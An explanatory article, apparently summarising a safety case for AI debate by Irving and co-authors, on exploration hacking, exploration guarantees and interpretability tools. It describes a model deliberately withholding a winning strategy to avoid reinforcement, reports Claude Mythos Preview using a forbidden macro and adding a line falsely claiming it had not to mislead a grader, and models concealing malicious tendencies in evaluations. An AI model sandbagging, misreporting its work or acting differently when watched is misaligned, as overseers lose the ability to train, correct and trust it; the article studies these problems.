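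The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Bob's usual counterarguments might win half his debates, while he knows one that would win 90% but doesn't want people to learn about it. If he would normally try it once in 1,000 debates, he would use it about 100 times in 100,000, and training could reinforce it. If he deliberately cuts that rate to once in a million, there is about a 90% chance that he never uses it in those 100,000 debates. His results would then level off, just as they would if he had no better counterargument.

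Irving and his co-authors therefore want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing strategies that would earn much more reward. Some of their ideas don't involve looking inside the model. A developer could have a trusted model make many attempts at an argument and use the best one to estimate what a trained debater should be able to achieve. The developer could also train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward then drops sharply, the earlier training had missed good attacks on her arguments.

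Researchers might also use the model's internals to predict whether debaters stopped improving during training because they had reached their best play or because they had failed to explore. They could study the structure of the weights to find out whether some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on the reward. The safety case describes these as early ideas and states a strong expectation that a solution will need new white-box techniques.

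An exploration guarantee may be easier to establish than the absence of deception. A developer only needs to determine whether a better-rewarded strategy was available, without defining scheming or deciding whether a representation of lying refers to Alice or Bob. But the guarantee helps only if the reward is good. If judges prefer false arguments that appeal to their biases, more thorough exploration will find more of those arguments.

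Text readings of a model's activations have already revealed hidden reasoning about rewards during training. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros, but the model used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the readings showed the model reasoning about a grader and treating the line as a way to mislead it, and none of this reasoning appeared in its output. This model was cheating to get a reward, whereas an exploration hacker gives one up. To catch an exploration hacker, a reading would have to show that the model had a better argument available and left it out.

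The verbalizer also takes too much compute to run on every word in a large training run, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Probes take much less compute, but a developer has to know what to look for before building one, and a counterargument that Bob has never used is hard to specify in advance.

Researchers can also use internal evidence to look for situations in which a model would behave differently than it does in tests. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, the Jacobian lens showed representations of concepts such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had concealed. The safety case suggests that a method for finding such situations might reveal exploration hacking. It might also help where even a few errors could be disastrous and developers can't rely on correcting the model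 afterwards.

Irving and his co-authors also propose combining debate with separate arguments, including ones based on a model's internals, so that the whole case might be reasonably good even if each argument is flawed. How much this helps depends on whether the arguments fail in the same situations. If debate misses 20% of Alice's lies and a probe misses 20%, together they miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but up to 20% if both miss the same lies.

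Debate and readings of the model's internal states might well both fail if the model has learned to deceive its overseers in general. The safety case currently has no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking. Its authors call this a major gap and don't think current techniques can make the overall argument strong.
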